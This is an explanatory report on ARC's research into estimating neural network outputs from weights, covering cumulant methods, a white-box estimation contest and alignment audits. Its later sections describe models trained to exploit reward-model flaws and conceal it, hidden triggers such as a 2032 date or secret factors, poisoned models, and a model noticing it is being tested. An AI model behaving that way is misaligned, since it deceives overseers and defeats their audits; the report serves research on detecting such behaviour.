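The mean is harder to calculate in the next layer. The neuron's output is exactly zero half the time, so it no longer follows a normal distribution. Neurons in the same layer also share inputs, so their outputs are correlated. The program therefore needs a compact description of how all the outputs vary together.

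### From layer to layer

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use cumulants for this description. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant is the average of

(X − mean of X)(Y − mean of Y)(Z − mean of Z)

and measures a three-way relationship that pairs of variables don't show. If X, Y and Z are the same variable, it measures how lopsided that variable is. For normal variables, all cumulants above second order are zero, so higher-order cumulants describe how far a distribution is from normal.

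The program chooses a maximum order K and works through the network:

1. It starts with the inputs, which are independent standard normals. Their variances are 1 and all their other cumulants are 0.
2. At each weight matrix W, it multiplies the cumulants by W. The vector of means μ becomes Wμ, and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. Higher orders need more copies of W.
3. At each activation function, it estimates the new cumulants from the old ones, using a series of polynomials that approximates the function.
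4. After the last layer, it returns the mean.

The multiplication step is exact, though it carries forward any error already in the cumulants. The program introduces new error at the activation functions, where it drops cumulants above order K and truncates the series.

We can see the effect by adding a second neuron to the example, with weights 5 and 0. Its value before the ReLU also has a standard deviation of 5, and its covariance with the first neuron's value is 3 × 5 + 4 × 0 = 15. The first term of the series is this covariance multiplied by both neurons' average slopes. A ReLU's slope is 1 for positive values and 0 for negative ones, so it averages ½ here, and the first term alone gives an estimate of ½ × ½ × 15 = 3.75. The exact covariance after the ReLUs is 4.49.

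The shortcut is much better for weakly related neurons. The table gives results for other pairs of neurons with a standard deviation of 5.

| Correlation before the ReLU | Covariance from the first term | Exact covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0.391 | 0.398 |
| 0.6 | 3.75 | 4.49 |
| 1 (a neuron with itself) | 6.25 | 8.52 |

In a random network with 256 neurons per layer, two different neurons typically have a correlation of about 1/16, so the shortcut is off by only about 2%. Correlations are weaker in wider networks. But a neuron has a correlation of 1 with itself, so the error for variances doesn't shrink with width. Wu and colleagues therefore separately calculate quantities in which the same neuron appears more than once, and when K is odd they also track one summary number from the next order up. Without these two changes, the method stopped improving with width and was no longer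 competitive with sampling.

For ReLUs, the program uses exact formulas to calculate one-neuron averages. For smoother functions such as tanh, it evaluates the function at 100 chosen points and takes a weighted average. The researchers concede that this step is arguably not mechanistic, and leave the question for later. The step is a small part of the method, but it shows how hard it is to apply the term "mechanistic".

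### The comparison with sampling

Running an input through a network of width n and fixed depth takes about n² multiplications, so estimating the average by sampling, with error ε, takes about n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that the best version of their method takes about n/ε², a factor of n fewer, because it stores the highest-order cumulants in a more compact form.

The theorem requires the number of layers to stay fixed while the width grows, and the weights to be independent normal draws with variance 2/n. The activation functions must be polynomials, which excludes ReLU, although the researchers think the proof can be extended. The accuracy target must be strict, with ε² no larger than about 1/n². The error bound is an average over random choices of the weights, so the estimate could be poor for an individual network. The theorem also gives no specific width above which the method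 outperforms simulation.

The researchers tested the method on random ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide. They used about 17 billion runs per network to find the true averages, then compared each method's squared error for the same amount of arithmetic.

With two hidden layers, sampling would need about 1,000 times as much arithmetic to be as accurate as the best versions of the method. With four, it would need 10 to 100 times as much. With eight, the method did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to fourth order, the highest order tested. Spreading the sampled inputs more evenly than random draws would make sampling up to ten times better, much less than the method's gains in shallow networks.

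The researchers conjecture that the squared error grows at most in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. If so, doubling the depth can multiply the fourth-order version's error by 16, and doubling the width would divide it by 16. The error of sampling doesn't depend on depth. Their measurements roughly fit this pattern in wide networks, but in narrow ones, tracking more cumulants sometimes made the estimate worse. Nobody yet knows how to match sampling in very deep random networks, or in narrow ones when the required accuracy is high.

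The method also compares better with sampling on the number of arithmetic operations than on running time. It still beat sampling on running time with two hidden layers, but ARC says that it often does worse on this measure, because nobody has made a serious effort to make the code fast. Better code could fix this, but fixing the loss of accuracy with depth requires new mathematics.

### Rare events and training

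The results on rare events matter more for ARC's purposes. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the value exceeded 3, so the average output became a probability. The networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the method used about as much arithmetic as running a network 5,695 times.

For events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, the new method's typical error was under 30% of the true probability. A sample of 5,695 random runs has about a 1% chance of including such an event, and when it does, it overestimates the probability by a factor of 100. The typical error of sampling is therefore about ten times the true probability, which is worse than always guessing zero. The new method was more accurate than every alternative for probabilities down to about 1 in 57 million. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

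One of the alternatives used sampling to estimate the mean and variance of the value before the final test, then assumed that the value was normally distributed. Adding an estimate of the third cumulant helped, and calculating that cumulant from the weights helped more. The improvement therefore came both from describing the tail better and from avoiding sampling error.

These estimates respond smoothly to changes in the weights, as a training loss (a measure of error) must. Wu and colleagues used them to train a small network to copy a random one. The random network was 16 neurons wide, the copy was 8, and both had four hidden layers. The program treated the pair as one larger network, calculated the average squared difference between their outputs, and adjusted the copy to reduce it. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on random batches with a similar amount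 of arithmetic per step.

The researchers suggest two reasons. First, their accuracy guarantees cover only random networks, and the copy became less random as it trained. Second, the errors in ordinary training vary from batch to batch and partly cancel out, while the calculated loss can be wrong in the same direction at every step.

### Averages that are hard to calculate

No fast method can calculate every network's average exactly, unless P = NP. A network with only three hidden neurons is enough to show this. Let a₁ to aₙ be whole numbers, let each xᵢ be a random bit, and let s = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ. For a whole number t, the network

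ReLU(s − t + 1) − 2 ReLU(s − t) + ReLU(s − t − 1)

outputs 1 when s equals t and 0 otherwise. Its average is therefore the fraction of subsets of the numbers that add up to t. Deciding whether there is any such subset is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard.

*The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019) uses the same problem to prove that even approximating the average output is NP-hard for networks whose neurons fail at random. Approximation is hard because the network in the proof multiplies its output by a factor so large that a single successful subset noticeably changes the average.

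Neither argument refutes the matching sampling principle, which only requires the estimator to do as well as sampling. Sampling can't solve these problems either. If one subset in 2¹⁰⁰ adds up to t, a billion runs will almost certainly all return 0.

For the same reason, the principle guarantees little about rare catastrophes. If an event has probability p, an estimator that always returns zero satisfies the inequality until sampling uses about 1/p runs. ARC therefore needs to do better than sampling on trained networks. It expects this to follow once a mechanistic estimator matches sampling everywhere, but the principle doesn't guarantee that it will.

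Problems that are hard in the worst case can also be manageable on average. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* estimates how many true-or-false assignments satisfy a random logic formula. The method multiplies in one clause at a time and simplifies the result after each step, keeping the parts most likely to affect the final average. It roughly matches or beats sampling on this problem and on estimating the chance that a random point satisfies many random linear inequalities. It does less well against sampling on the permanents of random matrices of zeros and ones (a permanent is like a determinant without the minus signs).

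Deliberately scrambled weights are a more serious problem for anyone reading a finished network. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. ARC concedes that standard analysis of a network scrambled this way would be hopeless in the worst case. This is one reason it wants to follow the network through training and record structure as it appears, before anything can hide it, though that would not help an auditor who receives only the final weights.

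### Inputs without a formula

The method starts from inputs with a known distribution, but nobody has a formula for the messages people send to a chatbot. ARC suggests putting a generative model in front of the network to turn random noise into, say, a picture of an animal, which the network then classifies. The combined system has a simple input distribution, but the program has to analyse the generative model as well.

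Another option is to estimate the distribution of inputs from samples, then use the weights to calculate the network's average behaviour over that distribution. Suppose an input is normally distributed with a known standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, and we want the probability that it exceeds 3. If the true mean is 0, this probability is 0.135%, and counting the inputs above 3 takes about 69 times as many samples to estimate it as accurately as calculating it from an estimated mean. But the calculated probability is reliable only if the distribution is normal far from its centre, where we have the least data.

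ARC accepts sampling for this purpose because training optimises the weights, but not the inputs, to look good to people. This reasoning is sensible for ordinary inputs but less convincing for inputs from someone trying to make the network misbehave.

### Matolcsi's critique

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, left doubtful that the research could achieve its main aims. ARC recommends Matolcsi's posts to its own readers. In one of them, *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property appears twice in 10,000 prompts, and the three are independent, all three occur together with probability

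(2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹²

If they always occur together, the probability is 25 million times higher. The correlation is a fact about people's prompts, so the network's weights may not contain it.

ARC usually answered that an estimate only needs to be as good as what the model itself "knows" about such correlations. Matolcsi spent a year at ARC and could not work out what this meant. ARC's newer plan of learning the inputs from samples is clearer, but in this example it would still need enough data to measure a very rare combination.

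Matolcsi also doubts that anyone can estimate the probabilities that matter, such as the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". The model could reach that ending in a vast number of unlikely ways. If it can search the internet, the probability also depends on what it finds there.

ARC hopes to avoid guessing the exact trigger for bad behaviour. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a model that behaves well until it believes the year is 2032. If testers showed it a fake newspaper from 2032, it might notice that the president named there was implausible. Testers could instead randomise the name and other details, so that a few of the possible newspapers are convincing, and estimate how often the model misbehaves across all of them. They wouldn't need to know which newspapers were convincing.

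Matolcsi answers with a trigger that is much harder to include in the input distribution. The trigger might be the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Any distribution the testers can write down gives the right factors an astronomically small probability, so even a good estimate would be too small to guide training. ARC accepts this is a problem. One idea is to describe inputs by a property, such as "the factors of this number", without having to produce an example. Nobody has shown that an estimator could work with such a description.

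Matolcsi also worries about which facts need explaining. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text does, and nothing inside the network explains that any further. But if researchers may treat this as a basic fact, they might also treat "the model behaves well when asked" as one, and overlook a model that is only pretending to behave well.

ARC's researchers replied in 2026 that they now want to explain everything the network computes, taking only facts about the data as given and preferring the simplest ones. For example, it is a simple fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", whereas the claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. This answer is better than ARC's 2025 one, but it will remain untested until ARC can explain a trained network of any complexity.

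### The work on trained networks

The method for random networks works because each neuron adds up many weakly related contributions, which makes its value before the ReLU close to normal. Training can create relationships that low-order cumulants miss. For example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let x₃ = x₁x₂. Any two of the three are independent, so their means and covariances are the same as for three independent signs. But the neuron

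ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

has an average output of ¼, compared with ⅛ if the signs were independent. A program that tracks only means and covariances can't distinguish the two cases. The third-order cumulant does, but a layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million triples, and training might make a few of them important, or a few of the 175 million sets of four.

ARC proposes giving the program advice about which of these relationships to track, and updating the advice at each training step. It compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and updating the advice to the inductive step. The advice might be a more structured random distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical draw.

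ARC has tried the limited case of a network with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer. Low-order cumulants of the hidden layer may no longer be enough, so the researchers rewrite the network as a polynomial in its inputs and supply the coefficients as advice. The average is then an infinite sum, which ARC can approximate by brute force when the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. In 2025 it was still looking for an efficient method for more moderate widths.

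Wu and Hilton tested simpler methods on trained transformers with one to four layers and roughly a million weights. They estimated the probability that a particular token would get the highest score, a rare event with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method was limited to about 100,000 runs. Of the methods that used the network's internals, the best ran random inputs, split each final activation vector into two parts, and recombined parts from different runs. If the two parts are independent, 1,000 runs provide a million combinations.

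The recombination method did better than plain sampling, but importance sampling did better still. Importance sampling draws inputs that make the event more common, then gives each one less weight to compensate. If an input is 10,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under the original, it counts as 1/10,000 of a run. Matolcsi considers this a negative result for ARC's approach. Hilton points out that the comparison doesn't cleanly separate reading the weights from running the network. Importance sampling used gradients from inside the network to choose its inputs, while the recombination method looked only at the last layer and had to run the network first.

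ARC has matched sampling on a trained network with 32 weights by analysing the network by hand, but has not managed to explain the one with 432 weights. Its public contest uses random networks. In its 2026 overview, ARC says it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which the weights have structure to explain, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". By November 2026, ARC had not announced a general method for trained networks.

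## Both approaches tested on the same task

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge (2026), a contest run by ARC and AIcrowd with $150,000 in prizes, tested both approaches on the same problem. Entrants wrote programs that receive the weights of a random ReLU network and estimate each neuron's average activation over standard normal inputs. A program could run the network on sampled inputs, calculate from the weights, or do both. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

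The grader compares the estimates for the last layer with averages from a billion runs. AIcrowd's *Problem Setup* gives the score for each network as

score = mean squared error × max(0.1, C/B)

where C is the computation the program used and B is its budget. Using half the budget halves the score, and lower scores are better. Below a tenth of the budget there is no further discount. Scores and errors here are in units of 10⁻⁷.

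Under this rule, doubling a sampler's runs halves its squared error but doubles the computation, so more runs don't improve its score once it uses more than a tenth of the budget. Beyond that point, a sampler can improve only by getting more accuracy from each run.

### Phase 1: deep networks

The Phase 1 networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons, and the budget allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes a team that entered both an analytic program and a sampler.

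The analytic program was similar to ARC's method but simpler. It tracked only means and covariances, treated every neuron's value before the ReLU as normally distributed, and used the average-slope shortcut for covariances. Its mean squared error on 100 public networks was 837.

The sampler started from plain random inputs, which gave an error of 117 with 5,000 runs. The team then made two changes:

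1. They ran every input x together with its mirror image −x. If a first-layer neuron receives 2 from one, it receives −2 from the other, so its activations are 2 and 0 and their average is 1. The pair's average no longer depends on which sign came up, which removes some of the noise. The error fell to 88.
2. They adjusted the inputs so that the sample's variances were exactly 1 and its covariances exactly 0, as in the true distribution. The error fell to 42.

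With 10,000 runs, the sampler scored 2.88 on the official grader. The analytic program scored 66.2, which is 23 times worse.

The calculation was somewhat more accurate than plain random sampling with the same amount of arithmetic. It took about as much arithmetic as 512 runs, which would have had an error of about 1,140, compared with 837 for the calculation. But the scoring rule counts every program as using at least a tenth of the budget, enough for about 6,500 runs. Going from 512 runs to 6,500 cuts a sampler's error nearly thirteenfold, while this calculation gained nothing from the extra allowance. Together with the 2.8-fold gain from the two changes, that would make the sampler's error about 26 times smaller than the calculation's, close to the measured gap.

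The team tried to improve the calculation by replacing the covariance shortcut with each of three more accurate formulas. All three made the final estimate worse, and the exact formula made it worst. According to the team, the error in the shortcut partly cancels the error from assuming normal distributions, so correcting only one leaves more of the other in the estimate.

### Better samplers and blends

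Other entrants chose their inputs more carefully. These networks have no biases, so doubling an input doubles every activation. This lets a program average over the length of the input with a formula and use its runs to cover different directions. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) ran the network on a fixed set of input directions spread very evenly around the sphere and scored 1.55. The method is still simulation-based, even though the directions aren't random, because the estimate comes from running the network.

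Choosing better fixed directions may bring little further improvement. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports another entrant's proof about a complete set of 66,048 such directions. For an idealised, infinitely wide network, no fixed set of that size can reduce the error measure by more than about 0.02%, unless it gives some inputs negative weight or adapts to the network.

Several teams used a calculation to correct a sampler. *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, by Team Puffi, describes an entry that scored 0.91. According to the census, the entry ran the evenly spread directions through the network and also calculated the averages at layer 9 from the weights. The difference between the sampled and calculated averages at that layer shows how far the chosen inputs are from typical. If the sampled average is 0.02 too high there, and such errors usually shrink by half before the last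 layer, the program can subtract about 0.01 from its final estimate. This correction reduced the final error by 17.6% and helped on 34 of 50 networks.

The correction worked because the calculation covered only the early layers, where it is accurate. *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* instead sampled through 31 layers and calculated the last one. According to the census, it scored 4.98, worse than the better pure samplers.

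Team Puffi also made a serious attempt at a purely analytic entry. In *Separate-Universe Response Closure for Deep ReLU Networks*, Cipo kept the third-order cumulants from ARC's method and used a compressed approximation for the fourth order. On 30 test networks, the error was 77% lower than with the ordinary third-order method, but nearly eight times as high as when running the network on the evenly spread directions. The team concedes in *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* that the entry did not do well.

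keenanpepper, in *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, trained a program on 500,000 random networks to predict averages from weights. It was nearly five times as accurate as the analytic method it was built on, but still scored 19.5. Its attention component took 61% of the computation, and removing it barely changed the answers.

| Phase 1 entry | Method | Score |
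|---|---|---|
| *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, analytic program | Means and covariances | 66.2 |
| keenanpepper | Calculation learned from other networks | 19.5 |
| Cipo | Cumulants with a compressed fourth order | 16.5 |
| The grader's comparison run | Plain sampling | 6.47 |
| *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* | Sampling, then a calculated last layer | 4.98 |
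| *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, sampler | Paired and adjusted random inputs | 2.88 |
| skye_nygaard | Evenly spread directions | 1.55 |
| Team Puffi | Evenly spread directions, corrected by calculation | 0.91 |

These public scores omit the best entries because their makers didn't publish their methods. AIcrowd removed two entries with implausibly low scores when Phase 1 closed, and the new leader, at 0.18, hadn't explained its method either. But the organisers could see more than the public, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* confirms that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of sampling.

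### Width against depth

In a reply to keenanpepper, another entrant measured how the result depends on the network's shape. They compared the basic method, which tracks only means and covariances, with plain sampling that used the same amount of arithmetic. The table shows the basic method's error divided by that of sampling, so the basic method is more accurate wherever the number is below 1.

| Layers | 64 wide | 256 wide | 1,024 wide |
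|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

The Phase 1 networks are close to the break-even point, with a ratio of 1.04 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.38. These are medians over networks because a few networks had much larger errors than the rest.

The calculation becomes less accurate in deeper networks because each layer receives the previous layer's errors and adds its own. The census reports that errors in the means pass from layer to layer at about their original size, so they accumulate. Adding third-order cumulants helps much less in deep networks. In one entrant's tests, it improved accuracy 46-fold at 4 layers but only 1.3-fold at 32.

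keenanpepper also tested how much better an ideal calculation would be. Given the true means and covariances at every layer, the program's error fell from 150 to 8.1. That would beat sampling with the same arithmetic, but keenanpepper estimates that it would improve the contest score by only about a factor of two. The obstacle at this shape is keeping the description of the activations accurate through 32 layers.

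### Phase 2: wider and shallower networks

For Phase 2, AIcrowd changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons each, explicitly to make methods like ARC's more competitive. The budget again allowed about 65,000 runs. With the new shape, the ratio in the table above falls from 1.04 to 0.12.

504aldo's *Everything we tried* describes an analytic entry that scored 0.054, while pure sampling scored about 12. Pure sampling would need about 3.7 million runs to match the entry's accuracy, but the entry used only as much arithmetic as 17,000 runs.

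ARC's published third-order algorithm would have taken 3.7 times the budget at this size. A full table of three-way relationships among 1,024 neurons has over a billion entries, so the algorithm stores it as a sum of pieces, one for each earlier ReLU layer. 504aldo's program rearranges the calculation so that each piece needs four large matrix multiplications instead of about seven. It then compresses the older pieces, because they become simpler as they pass through more layers. The next ReLU uses only the table entries that measure how lopsided the distribution of each neuron's values is and how each neuron's squared deviation varies with every other neuron.

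| Stage of 504aldo's entry | Error | Share of budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means and covariances (ARC's example program) | 39.3 | 2% | 3.93 |
| Third-order cumulants added | 0.446 | 50% | 0.222 |
| Approximate fourth order added | 0.226 | 49% | 0.111 |
| Small refinements and much cheaper arithmetic | 0.213 | 25% | 0.054 |

Third-order cumulants reduced the error 88-fold here. The program never runs the network, but it relies on a few constants that 504aldo fitted on eight public networks. Claude wrote all its code, and 504aldo chose the directions and ran the experiments.

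504aldo was in about tenth place. On 10 September the leader's score was about 0.027, and 504aldo didn't know how the leading entries worked. They are unlikely to be ordinary samplers, because a plain sampler would have to improve more than 400-fold to match the leader, and the sampling changes in the Phase 1 write-ups gave improvements of less than 10-fold.

Blending still helped with weaker calculations. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) combined 75% of a means-and-covariances estimate with 25% of a sampled one. The calculation scored 4.05 by itself and the sampler 10.7, but the blend scored 3.04. This is possible because the two sets of errors were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. If they were completely unrelated, the blend's squared error would be

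0.75² × 4.05 + 0.25² × 10.7 ≈ 2.95

The small correlation accounts for most of the remaining difference.

The same arithmetic shows why a blend wouldn't help 504aldo. A sampler using a tenth of the budget would have an error of about 120, compared with 0.213 for the calculation. Even with the best possible weighting, blending the two would reduce the calculation's error by less than 0.2%, while increasing the share of the budget used from 25% to 35%. 504aldo also looked for a way to use the calculation to reduce the sampler's noise. This would have had to cut the variance at least 33-fold to be worthwhile, but the best available reduction was 1.5-fold.

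These are public scores from August and September 2026, before submissions closed on 17 October. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says the prizes depend on a final run on new networks, so the rankings could change. But the more than 200-fold difference between 504aldo's entry and pure sampling is too large for a new draw of random networks to reverse.

These results may not carry over to trained networks, where low-order cumulants can miss relationships that training creates.

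### Rare outputs of trained transformers

Wu and Hilton's study of rare tokens used trained transformers, but neither of the two families of methods it compared reads the weights the way ARC's method does. Wu and Hilton found the true rates with about four billion runs per input distribution, then allowed each method a tiny fraction as many.

They measured the error of an estimate q against the true probability p by

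p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The measure is zero when the estimate is right, 6.7 when it is ten times too low, and 1.4 when it is ten times too high. It therefore penalises an auditor more for underestimating a danger than for exaggerating it. An estimate of zero would make the measure infinite, so each method's results were given a small fitted correction.

One importance-sampling method uses gradients to adjust the probability of each input token separately. Another uses gradients to change an input a little at a time, and tends to keep changes that raise the target's score. The extrapolation methods, such as the one that recombines parts of recorded activations, run the model only on ordinary random inputs.

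Importance sampling did best overall, and extrapolation also did better than plain sampling. The models were small and nothing had been done to hide the inputs that produced the token, so gradients could guide the search for them. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains a password, the gradients at nearby inputs may not point towards the password. Extrapolation doesn't need to find the password, but it works only if the activations on ordinary inputs contain some trace of the misbehaviour.

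### Audits for hidden behaviour

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and other people try to discover it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran one at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They invented a list of flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model to exploit these flaws, even when this made its answers worse, and to hide that it was doing so.

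Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it messages, failed.

This is weaker evidence for the value of studying internals than it seems, because the fourth team also lacked the training data. Some of that data described the invented flaws, so a team with access could find the answer by searching it. The successful teams used a mixture of such searches, behavioural tests and sparse dictionaries. Because only one team had restricted access, we can't tell how much the internals contributed.

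Automated investigators can repeat an audit many times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic gave a similar task to an agent that could talk to the model and inspect its features. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. Much of the difficulty seems to be deciding which leads to follow.

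*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country. The models don't admit to the behaviour when asked. The same investigating agent audits them with different sets of tools, so differences in success are easier to attribute to the tools than in the four-team game.

The agent did best with tools that had another language model write many varied prompts for the target. Tools that examined the target's internals sometimes helped, but less. Some tools produced good evidence when researchers tested them separately, yet didn't help the agent reach the right answer. Models that had learned the planted behaviour from documents were much easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations.

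Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to use a secret, such as the user's sex, while denying any knowledge of it. The strongest technique overall was to write the first few words of the model's reply and let it continue. This requires more control than an ordinary chat window allows, but it doesn't require access to weights or activations.

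Most of the "white-box" tools in these audits record or change activations. The audits therefore compare levels of access to a running model, and a poor result for white-box tools doesn't show that reading weights works poorly. The closest test of weight reading is Goworek and colleagues' experiment, in which GPT-6 Astra usually distinguished a poisoned language model from a clean one but never found the trigger. An auditor would usually also have to identify the behaviour, often without a clean model for comparison.

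### Models that recognise a test

Behavioural tests rely on a model acting the same way in a test as in real use. If the model can tell the two apart, good behaviour in the test is weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. More tests of the same kind don't help, because their inputs are also drawn from a different distribution than the inputs in real use.

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research tested early versions of the model and found no serious misbehaviour, but that the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. Because of this, Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

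Recorded activations have the same limitation, since they come from the same test inputs. An auditor may still find a sign in them that the model has recognised the test, and can try suppressing that signal during the run. The weights are the same in testing and in use, so reading them avoids the problem in principle, but nobody can yet read enough of a large model's weights to replace the tests.

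| Task | Network | What did best | Condition that decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activations, Phase 1 | Random, 32 layers of 256 neurons | Variations of sampling, some corrected by calculation | Errors in the calculation accumulated with depth |
| Average activations, Phase 2 (public scores) | Random, 16 layers of 1,024 neurons | Calculation from weights, among published methods | Greater width and less depth kept the cumulants accurate |
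| Rates of rare outputs | Trained transformers with one to four layers | Importance sampling | Gradients could guide the search for inputs |
| Finding a hidden objective, four teams | One Anthropic language model | Teams with the weights and training data | Unclear, since the fourth team had neither |
| Finding hidden behaviours, *AuditBench* | 56 language models | Tools that generate varied prompts | Whether the agent could turn a tool's output into an answer |
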